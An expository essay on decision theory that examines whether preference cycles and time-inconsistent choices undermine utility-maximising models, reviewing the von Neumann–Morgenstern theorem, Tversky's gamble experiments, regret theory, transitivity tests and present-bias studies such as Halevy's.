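# Do intransitive and time-inconsistent preferences undermine utility-maximising models of agents?

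## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises utility?

Economists and decision theorists usually describe choice with utility theory. In this theory, an agent (usually a person, but sometimes a firm or a computer program) ranks its options and takes the one it ranks highest. If the ranking is orderly enough, a theorist can assign each option a number, higher for better, and describe the agent as choosing the option with the highest number. An agent maximises utility when its choices fit this description. Economists base theories of saving, insurance and consumer spending on this model, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how very capable AI systems will behave.

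The theory requires preferences to be "orderly enough", but experiments suggest that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that they sometimes abandon a plan when the day comes, even though they have learned nothing new. How much this damages the theory depends on what the theory claims.

### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison made from someone's point of view. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, she ranks tea above coffee. Tea need not be the better drink, and she may not much like either. If she ranks them equally, she is indifferent between them.

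Theorists usually ask two things of a set of preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. (The technical version replaces "prefers" with "ranks at least as high as", so that it covers ties too.)

Completeness is the more demanding of the two, because an agent may have no judgement about how two options compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Whether this person's preferences are incomplete depends on how preference is defined. Some economists define it by choice, so that a person prefers whatever they pick. Preferences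 are then automatically complete, since a person facing two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made that judgement.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number and tied options get the same number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this result unsurprising, since if you can put the options in a line, you can number them along it.

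A preference cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, is what makes the numbering impossible. Say that Ann is looking at three flats. She prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is quieter, and C to A because C is nearer her work. Write u(A) for the number that goes with flat A. Her preferences then require

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).

Together, these imply u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible whatever numbers we assign. Her preferences also give her no way to choose among all three flats at once, since whichever she takes, she would rather have another.

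So far the numbers represent only the order of preference. If Ann had ranked the flats from best to worst, 1,000, 2 and 1 would represent her ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and thought people preferred one option to another because it pleased them more. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure that quantity, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility a way of representing it. A utility function can therefore represent the preferences of someone who ranks every option by how much it helps strangers, just as it can represent those of a selfish person.

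### Gambles, and the theorem about them

Most real choices are gambles, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one coin toss yields prizes numbered 2 or 4, and another yields prizes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of preference, changing the 5 to a 10 preserves that order and gives the second toss the higher average.

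In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to fix the distances between utilities, as Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

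This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences permit this assumption if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure things.

The third axiom is continuity. If the agent ranks B between a worse option A and a better option C, then it finds some lottery between A and C exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the risk. Many people who balk at this when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, accepting a small risk of being killed.

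The fourth axiom is independence. If the agent ranks lottery B at least as high as lottery A, it must still do so after each is mixed with the same chance of some further outcome, because the part they share should not affect the comparison.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, lists a fifth axiom, under which only the final probabilities of the prizes matter, not the number of draws that produce them. Other presentations include this assumption in the technical set-up. It is stronger than it looks, because it excludes anyone who enjoys or detests gambling itself.

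The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4. Utilities therefore can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both place Bangkok three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one has always longed to see Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

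Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Maurice Allais devised the standard example in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice you may have $2,400 for certain, or else a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing whatever you do. One option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. For an expected-utility maximiser the first answer implies

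0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500),

and the second answer implies the same line with the sign reversed. No utility function over sums of money delivers both. There is no cycle here and no change of mind over time, so an agent can be free of both faults and still not maximise expected utility. (Some theorists rescue the axiom by redescribing the outcome: getting nothing when you could have had $2,400 for sure is nothing plus a disappointment.)

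The theorem is a representation result, which means it shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, a certain mathematical description of them exists. It does not show that the agent computes expected utilities, or that the numbers measure any quantity inside it. As Stefánsson puts it, "the utility is simply a way of numerically describing the preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records a similar worry about Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The worry is that these numbers might have little to do with what the agent believes and wants. The notes add a reply, that the best explanation of such well-ordered preferences may be that the agent really does have those beliefs and desires.

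Some economists accept the thin reading because they want a formula that predicts choices, whatever produces those choices. Their critics also want utility to explain choices and guide them. Saying that someone bought insurance *because* it had the highest expected utility for her, or advising her to buy it for that reason, requires utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. Both readings are common, and arguments about "utility maximisers" often switch between them.

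The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. In *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski states the result correctly, then takes it to mean that rational decision-making aims for the best average case. This reading requires a further premise, that rational agents obey all four axioms, which the theorem does not prove.

### Choices over time

The four axioms also constrain only the preferences an agent has at one moment. An agent can satisfy all four on Monday and again on Tuesday, yet undo on Tuesday what it planned on Monday, because a different utility function fits its preferences each day. An agent can have either failing, intransitivity or time inconsistency, without the other.

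To handle choices between costs and benefits that fall at different dates, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, call intertemporal choices, economists add a rule for discounting: later benefits count for less. The usual rule has a constant rate. Each further period of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same number δ, a little below 1, so the value today of a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on is

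u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

If δ is 0.95 a week, a benefit worth 100 units of utility in ten weeks is worth about 59.9 today, and one worth 110 in eleven weeks is worth about 62.6, so the agent plans to wait for the larger. After ten weeks, the choice is between 100 now and 110 a week later, which is then worth 104.5, so the agent still waits. Both values have grown by the same factor, so their ratio is still 1.045. The only delay that affects the choice is the week between the two benefits, which stays the same as they approach.

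Now suppose the rate is not constant. The agent gives full weight to the present, a weight of 0.80 to next week and 0.76 to the week after. A week before the smaller benefit is available, it is worth 80 and the larger one is worth 83.6, so the agent plans to wait. When the week is up, the smaller is worth 100 and the larger 88, so the agent takes the smaller. This is time inconsistency, which means planning one choice for a later date and preferring another when that date comes, despite having learned nothing relevant. The cause here is present bias, which is extra weight on the present relative to every later date.

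Robert Strotz argued in the mid-1950s that if the weight on a benefit depends only on how far off it is, only constant-rate discounting keeps plans stable. The utilities must also stay the same, since an agent whose tastes change may abandon its plans at any discount rate. Paul Samuelson, who set out the model in 1937, chose the constant rate for simplicity and denied that it had any bearing on how people ought to choose. Within a few decades, many economists were treating constant-rate discounting as the only rational kind.

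### Prices and demand

Economists observe purchases but seldom preferences. The regularity they trust most about purchases is the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things equal. The law makes no reference to preferences or utility, so it is reasonable to ask how much it depends on assumptions about them.

The law depends heavily on the condition "other things equal", as the table shows. The figures, for punnets of strawberries sold in a town each week, are invented.

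| Price of strawberries | Punnets bought when raspberries are cheap | Punnets bought when raspberries are dear |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | 130 |
| $3 | 80 | 110 |
| $4 | 60 | 90 |

Each column of quantities, plotted against price, is a demand curve. If raspberries stay cheap and the price of strawberries rises from $2 to $3, purchases of strawberries fall from 100 punnets to 80. This is a movement along the curve, the kind of change the law of demand describes. If raspberries become expensive, people buy 30 more punnets of strawberries at every price. This is a shift in demand, which is a change in the amount bought at every price caused by something other than the good's own price.

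If both things happen in the same month, the price of strawberries rises from $2 to $3 while purchases rise from 100 to 110. The law still holds, because each column still falls as the price rises, but someone who saw only those two pairs of numbers might think it had failed. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Demand Curve* gives the real example of cotton, which cost more in 2013 than in 2012 even though the world consumed more of it.

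Economists readily use this explanation. In his entry on demand for Econlib, an online economics library, David Henderson remarks that if an economist reported that consumption rose with price, other economists would assume that something besides price was responsible. He does give one awkward case, a car wax that buyers strongly resisted until the seller raised its price from $0.69 to $1.69. Buyers could not judge the wax before using it, feared it would damage their paintwork and took the low price as a bad sign. Assuming a hidden shift is reasonable when there is independent evidence of one, such as the expensive raspberries. Without such evidence, no possible observation could count against the law.

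### Describing agents and judging them

The usual objection to having preferences that no utility function fits is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it could have kept and less money. Suppose Ann would pay a little to swap flat B for A, C for B, and A for C. If she starts with A, a dealer can charge her to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, so that she ends up with her original flat and less money. Gustafsson (2022) claims that arguments of this kind can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, not only transitivity.

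A coherence argument extends this idea to capable agents in general. The argument is that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are plans that do worse by the agent's own preferences than another plan open to it. The conclusion is that capable agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that anyone with a consistent direction in which to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximiser.

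The utility model thus faces two questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. The first is whether the model describes real agents, such as shoppers, savers and the AI systems now in use. Experiment and observation can answer this, but a proof that cyclic preferences leave an agent worse off would not show that nobody has them. The second is whether an agent must fit the model to be rational, or to be good at getting what it wants. Experiments on people cannot settle this, because people can fall short of a standard that is correct. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is that expected utility theory may need replacing as a description of choice but remains the unchallenged standard for rational choice. Many philosophers reject the second part of that view.

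## Do people's preferences really run in cycles?

It is easy to construct an example in which a careful person's preferences run in a cycle. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines someone comparing three universities by research, teaching and outside influence. From best to worst, the universities rank A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on influence. If she cares equally about the three criteria and prefers whichever university wins on more of them, she prefers A to B (for research and influence), B to C (for research and teaching) and C to A (for teaching and influence).

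Nurmi credits the idea to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May also had people choose between possible partners with different combinations of traits, and some of their choices formed cycles. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory "cannot reflect, even to an approximation, the existing preferences of individuals".

That was a large conclusion to draw from people who had answered each question only once, since a single mistake can turn a ranking into a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed seven preference experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s, including May's, and judged that none had detected a significant violation of transitivity. He thought the experimenters had lacked a theory of where to look for one.

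### Tversky's five gambles

Amos Tversky, a psychologist, built options that ought to produce cycles if anything would. Each of his five gambles had a single prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble on a card, with the prize printed as a number and the chance of winning drawn as the black part of a disc. It is easy to see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but hard to tell 7/24 of a disc from 8/24. Tversky therefore expected some people to ignore the discs when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The discs for a and e differ visibly, so he expected the same people to prefer e to a.

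Tversky first tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates. Eight of them took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also took e over a, and he invited only these eight to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Because people do not always answer the same question in the same way, Tversky counted x as preferred to y if the person chose x more than half the time. Transitivity then requires that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and a violation of it is called a majority cycle.

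Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, and Tversky judged five of these statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b on 75% of trials, b over c on 85%, c over d on 80% and d over e on 85%, yet chose a over e on only 15%. Every violation was in the direction Tversky had predicted.

He explained them by a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. An employer who follows the rule first compares two applicants' IQ scores. If the scores differ by more than three points, she takes the applicant with the higher score, and otherwise she takes the more experienced one. This is reasonable, since IQ scores are imprecise, but several differences that are each too small to count can add up to one that does. One participant described his own choices between the gambles in almost these terms. When Tversky asked whether choosing this way might lead to intransitivities, he replied,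 "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants. Tversky again selected the promising participants (15 of 36), and he adjusted the differences between applicants to how large a difference each person would ignore. About 31% of the trios of applicants were cyclic, compared with about 20% expected if people satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and merely wavered in their choices.

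### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Economists came to study cycles through a different anomaly, preference reversal. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported it in 1971, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought it to economists' attention in 1979. Experimenters offer people two bets, a safer one with a good chance of a modest prize and a long shot with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, name a higher price for the long shot. The opposite combination is much less common.

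If people's stated prices match what the bets are worth to them, a preference reversal implies a cycle. Suppose someone values the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3, but chooses the safer bet. Then she prefers the long shot to $4 in cash, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot.

However, the prices people state may not match what the bets are worth to them. Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that people use different mental processes for pricing and for choosing, so no single set of preferences lies behind both. Some economists suspected that the reversals came from how experimenters rewarded accurate pricing. Experimenters usually drew an offer at random and bought the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as the seller's stated price. Otherwise the seller played the bet. An expected-utility maximiser does best under this scheme by stating what the bet is worth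 to her. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that people who violate the independence axiom can do better by stating a different price, even if their preferences are transitive. On this account, reversals could come from violations of independence, as in Allais's puzzle, rather than from cyclic preferences.

In *Preference Reversal*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989) avoided the difficulty by leaving out prices, and reproduced preference reversals with choices alone. For *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), they designed an experiment in which neither pricing nor the payment scheme could generate systematic cycles. They still found systematic cycles, in the direction that earlier reversals would suggest.

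They had predicted this direction from regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s. In this theory, a person choosing between two options compares what she would get from each in every situation that might arise. One large gap troubles her more than two smaller gaps that add up to it. In an invented example, someone will draw one of three equally likely tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
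|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer bet | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $4 | $4 | $4 |

Suppose the weight of a gap is its square. For each pair of options, we add up the squared gaps on the tickets where the first option pays more, and separately on the tickets where the second pays more.

| Comparison | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
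| Long shot or safer bet | 4² = 16 | 6² = 36 | Safer bet |
| Safer bet or sure sum | 2² + 2² = 8 | 4² = 16 | Sure sum |
| Sure sum or long shot | 4² + 4² = 32 | 6² = 36 | Long shot |

So she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, a sure $4 to the safer bet, and the long shot to a sure $4. She would price the long shot above $4 and the safer bet below $4, yet choose the safer bet over the long shot, as people do in the classic preference reversal.

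The general theory replaces the squares with a function Ψ(x, y), which gives the pull of getting x rather than y. The person prefers the option for which the sum of these pulls, weighted by the probabilities, is positive. The pull of y against x is the same size with the opposite sign, and for any three sums of money x > y > z,

Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

If the two sides were always equal, regret theory would reduce to expected utility theory and there would be no cycles. With the inequality, options arranged like those in the table can produce cycles in only one direction. This makes the theory testable, because errors that favoured neither direction would produce both kinds of cycle about equally often. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) reports the same lopsided pattern in a replication and rules out the splitting of one event into two columns of the payoff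 table as its cause.

### Can transitive people produce cycles?

Someone's answers can form a cycle even when her preferences don't. If she tosses a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so she will produce one a quarter of the time. Tversky's repeated questions and the lopsided cycles that Loomes and colleagues found both seem to rule out an explanation this simple. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober showed in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that people whose preferences are always transitive can produce lopsided majority cycles too.

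In one example, a student called Jim meets his adviser on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Each time, he lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day.

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

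Over many weeks, Jim finds that the adviser picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her three orders are the same as those in Nurmi's universities example, where one person combined all three at once and ended up with a cyclic preference. The adviser uses only one order a day, so she never has a cyclic preference.

Her answers are also more likely to form one cycle than its reverse. If Jim asks his three questions on separate days picked at random, the chance that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The chance of the reverse cycle is (1/3)³, or about 4%. People whose rankings shift between questions could therefore produce even a large excess of cycles in one direction, so such an excess is weaker evidence for regret theory than it seems.

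Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a better test. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, she must hold both preferences together at least 80% of the time. If she is transitive at each moment, she also prefers A to C on all those occasions, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, writing P(A, B) for how often she chooses A over B,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

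This is the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person with figures of 90%, 90% and 70% breaks it, although she has no majority cycle. When there are at most five options and people must always pick one, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choices if and only if every inequality of this kind holds.

Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%. Adding the first two proportions and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which breaks the triangle inequality. With only 20 choices per pair, though, chance can easily produce a violation. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that if a mixture of rankings had produced his choices, departures at least this large would occur about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight participants, whom he had selected for their tendency to produce cycles, broke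 some triangle inequality, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his majority cycles was significant under the right one.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. They updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, a range of $22.40 to $28.00, and added a set of gambles with equal expected winnings and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in every set. Of the 54 sets of answers, two broke the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such violations.

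This is good evidence that strong cycles are rare, even with gambles chosen to provoke them, but weaker evidence against mild ones. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers who did not fit the mixture model, drawn evenly from all the possible patterns that break the inequalities, and their test detected 77% of them. The test would be less likely to detect people whose choices break the inequalities only slightly. Regenwetter and colleagues also accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same answers.

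The rescue comes at a price, too. Jim's adviser has a reason to rank the places differently on Wednesday, because she is in a different building. A student looking at the same discs ten minutes later has no such reason, and the mixture model sets no limit on how often her ranking may change. She is transitive at every moment, but no single utility function describes her for the length of an experiment. (Whether we may always put such changes down to changed tastes is a separate dispute.)

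### The replies, and a test that uses response times

Defenders of cycles have kept looking for evidence. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals had majority cycles of the predictable kind, although Jim's adviser has one of those too. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found evidence of them under the triangle inequality as well. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, answered that transitive people could have made those choices if their rankings varied and they sometimes made mistakes. Counts of choices alone seem unlikely to settle this argument, because critics can explain each new pattern with a model that allows slightly more noise.

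In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked at how long people took to choose. Psychologists have long known that people answer easy questions faster and more consistently than hard ones. A choice is hard when the person is nearly indifferent between the options, which is also when noise is most likely to make them pick the one they like less. If noise causes cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice.

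Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked this on two existing collections of lottery choices. They called a choice fast if the person's average time for it was below that person's median. In one collection, the average participant had about 20 majority cycles out of a possible 95, and every choice was fast in 54% of these cycles. In the other, the average was about 47 out of a possible 306, and every choice was fast in 90% of the cycles.

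This simple count doesn't exclude Jim's adviser, who might answer quickly every day. But response times can still identify her. If she scores the nearest place 3, the next 2 and the farthest 1, A beats B by one point on two days and loses by two points on the third, so she should be quicker on the day she picks B. Someone who really preferred A overall would not show this pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a more formal method that combines response times with choice frequencies, and conclude that a substantial share of the cycles cannot come from transitive preferences plus noise, whether those preferences are fixed or shifting.

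They say this settles the debate. It does if speed reliably shows how strongly someone prefers an option. But people who care little about the result might also answer quickly because one feature is easy to compare, as the printed prizes were in Tversky's experiment. Still, this is the best evidence so far that some cycles are real, and critics now have to explain the response times as well as the choices.

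The most common cycles in these data run the opposite way to Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance in return for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants chose the larger prize in the small steps and the better chance in the large one. In both cases, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the same overall trade-off when they saw it all at once. The evidence for Tversky's particular rule is weaker than the evidence for this general pattern. Birnbaum (2010) tested several lexicographic semiorders on choices between gambles and found few people whose answers fitted any of them.

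### Children, colours and novelty

Young children seem to produce far more cycles than adults. *Transitivity and the Money Pump* (Block and Barnett, 2012) cites *The effects of novelty and choice materials on the intransitivity of preferences* (Bradbury and Ross, 1990) for the percentage of intransitive choices by age: 83% at four, 78% at seven, 52% at ten and 23% at twelve, then 41% at thirteen and 13% among adults. Economists sometimes cite these numbers to suggest that people's preferences become more transitive as they grow up.

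Bradbury and Ross connect the cycles to a liking for novelty, which also declines through childhood. Suppose a child sees red and blue and picks blue. Next she sees blue and green, and picks green because it is new. Then she sees green and red, and picks red because she has just had green. Her choices form a cycle, but they might not have if she had seen the pairs in a different order, and she may have no lasting preference among the colours.

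The comparison with adults is also less reliable than it looks from the percentages. In Bradbury and Ross's new studies, children aged six, eight and ten chose between line drawings, while adults chose between photographs of faces. The adults avoided novelty and had far fewer cycles, but the change of material may account for some of the difference. In the blog post *Intransitivity Experiments and Irrationality*, erasmuse (2004) raises another doubt, about a version of the test that used coloured squares. Nobody has much reason to care which square they pick, and an adult who dislikes contradicting himself may invent an order and stick to it. He also takes the percentages to be shares of people, whereas Block and Barnett take them to be shares of choices. The distinction matters because a child who judges many trios of colours at random will almost certainly produce at least one cycle, but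 cycles in 83% of all trios would be far above the 25% expected from random answers.

### Where stable cycles arise

The estimated share of adults with stable cycles depends on how much noise we assume. Six of Tversky's original 18 students had majority cycles, but a mixture of rankings fit badly for only one of them, and the Illinois experiment also found one in 18. Response times suggest a higher figure, since the average participant had all-fast cycles in 11% to 14% of the cases where one was possible. So for most trios of options, most adults probably have no stable cycle, though a fair number may have one somewhere.

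Preferences are most likely to run in cycles when a series of options trades one quality against another in small steps, and the size of the steps matters. Tversky gave another 36 students a short version of his test, and 13 of them leaned towards a cycle with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he kept the original chances but cut the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to 10.

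Tversky thought the same thing happened in shops. A man plans to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a small difference. Each later extra also seems to add little, until the price reaches $2,593. He might then prefer the basic car, because he would never have paid $504 for all the extras together, but he usually doesn't find out because he is no longer comparing the two. Tversky also cites evidence that people who notice their own cycles tend to change their choices to remove them.

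Tversky still doubted that choosing this way was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to much the same choice as weighing everything would. It goes wrong when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as he had done.

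## Do people abandon their plans merely because time passes?

Someone whose preferences never form a cycle may still fail to do what she planned. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a fixed period. She knows exactly what she will want and what she will have, and she chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz asked whether she would keep to it if she were free to reconsider and everything turned out as she expected.

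Suppose she has $220 to spend over three days. She gives full weight to today and a weight of 0.6 to each later day, and she divides her money in proportion to these weights (as she will if the utility of a sum is its logarithm). She plans to spend $100 today, $60 tomorrow and $60 the day after. The next morning she has $120 left, but that day now has a weight of 1 instead of 0.6. So, by the same rule, she spends $75 and leaves $45 for the last day.

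The trouble arises because her weights depend on how far off a day is. Strotz contrasts this with a weight that depends on the calendar date. He might care more about drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that extra weight would not change as the day approached.

To see why only constant-rate discounting avoids this, write w(n) for the weight on a benefit n years away. In 1956, a planner gives 1957 and 1958 the weights w(1) and w(2). A year later, their weights are w(0) and w(1). She will divide her goods between the two years as she planned only if the ratio is unchanged:

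w(1)/w(0) = w(2)/w(1).

The same must hold for every later pair of years, so each weight has to be the same fraction of the one before. If w(0) is 1, then w(n) = kⁿ for some number k, which is constant-rate discounting.

Strotz called people with other weights "spendthrifts" if they never notice the problem. Those who do notice can bind themselves in advance, which he called precommitment. Otherwise they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

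### The present-bias formula

Economists usually describe present bias with a formula that David Laibson popularised in 1997. A reward available now counts fully. A reward of value x that is t periods away is worth

βδᵗx.

Here δ is the constant discount factor from ordinary discounting, and β is a further discount applied once to anything not available now. If β is 1, the formula reduces to constant-rate discounting.

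Suppose someone has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, and each dollar is worth one unit of value to her before discounting. On day 0 she compares $100 on day 30 with $120 on day 31. They are worth 60 and 72 to her, so she plans to wait for the $120. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100 but the $120 is still worth 72, so she takes the $100.

Impatience alone would not make people abandon their plans. Someone with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.8 a day also takes the $100 on day 30, but he planned to from the start. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, points out that steep constant-rate discounting predicts short-sighted choices in general, but not temptation or self-control problems.

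Psychologists more often use a hyperbola, in which the reward is worth x/(1 + kt). If k is 0.5 a day, the $100 and the $120 are both worth 40 three days before the $100 is due. After that, the person prefers the $100. In the β and δ model, she switches only when she can have the $100 immediately.

### Why one day's answers are not enough

Most of the classic evidence for present bias comes from people who answered several questions on the same day. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995), 82% preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one four weeks later, but only 37% preferred the smaller sum when the two were 26 and 30 weeks away. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) says researchers widely assume, as Richard Thaler did in 1981, that people who choose to wait when both sums are distant will change their minds once the smaller sum is available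 immediately.

An experiment in which people choose between near and distant rewards all at one time doesn't show that they abandon their plans, because nobody in it has had the chance to break one. Read and colleagues imagine a boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he wants to buy her a present, but he prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. In week 26 she won't have a birthday coming up, so he will still want to wait.

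Distrust can produce the same answers. Suppose you can have $100 in cash now, but any later payment is a post-dated cheque with an 85% chance of being good. You should take $100 now over $110 in four weeks, because the cheque is worth only $93.50 on average. You should also prefer a cheque for $110 in 30 weeks to one for $100 in 26, since both carry about the same risk. If the $100 cheque turns out to be good in week 26, the other probably is too, so you keep to your plan.

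Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three properties that these experiments tend to conflate. Suppose you choose today between $100 now and $110 in a week.

- If your preferences are stationary, you make the same choice today between $100 in four weeks and $110 in five. Only the amounts and the gap between them matter.
- If they are time-invariant, you make the same choice in four weeks' time between $100 then and $110 a week later. Your attitude to delay has not changed with the date.
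- If they are time-consistent, what you choose today for weeks four and five is what you choose when week four arrives.

Each property requires a different pair of the three answers to match, so any two properties imply the third. Keren and Roelofsma showed a failure of stationarity, which implies a broken plan only if we assume time invariance. Neither the boy nor the holder of the cheques satisfies that assumption. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, while stationarity has none.

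### Asking the same people again

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They attended weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort, and they had reason to trust that it would arrive. Each student chose between $100 and various sums, from $99 to $110, a week later, both with the $100 available immediately and with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, with the $100 now available immediately. A few students in each class were paid according to these choices, and the rest according to similar choices based on $10.

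The table classifies the 117 students who completed the experiment and gave usable answers. The last column counts those who were less willing to wait in week four than they had planned to be.

| Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | Students | Less willing to wait than planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 | – |
| No | No | Yes | 15 | – |
| Yes | No | No | 25 | 18 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 | 3 |
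| No | No | No | 24 | 16 |

So 61 of the 117, or 52%, were time-inconsistent. If we ignore differences of a dollar, which might only reflect near-indifference, the number falls to 47, or 40%. A test on one day would have missed the 25 students whose preferences were stationary but who changed their plans. It would also have wrongly classed 15 students as time-inconsistent because their preferences weren't stationary, though they kept to their plans.

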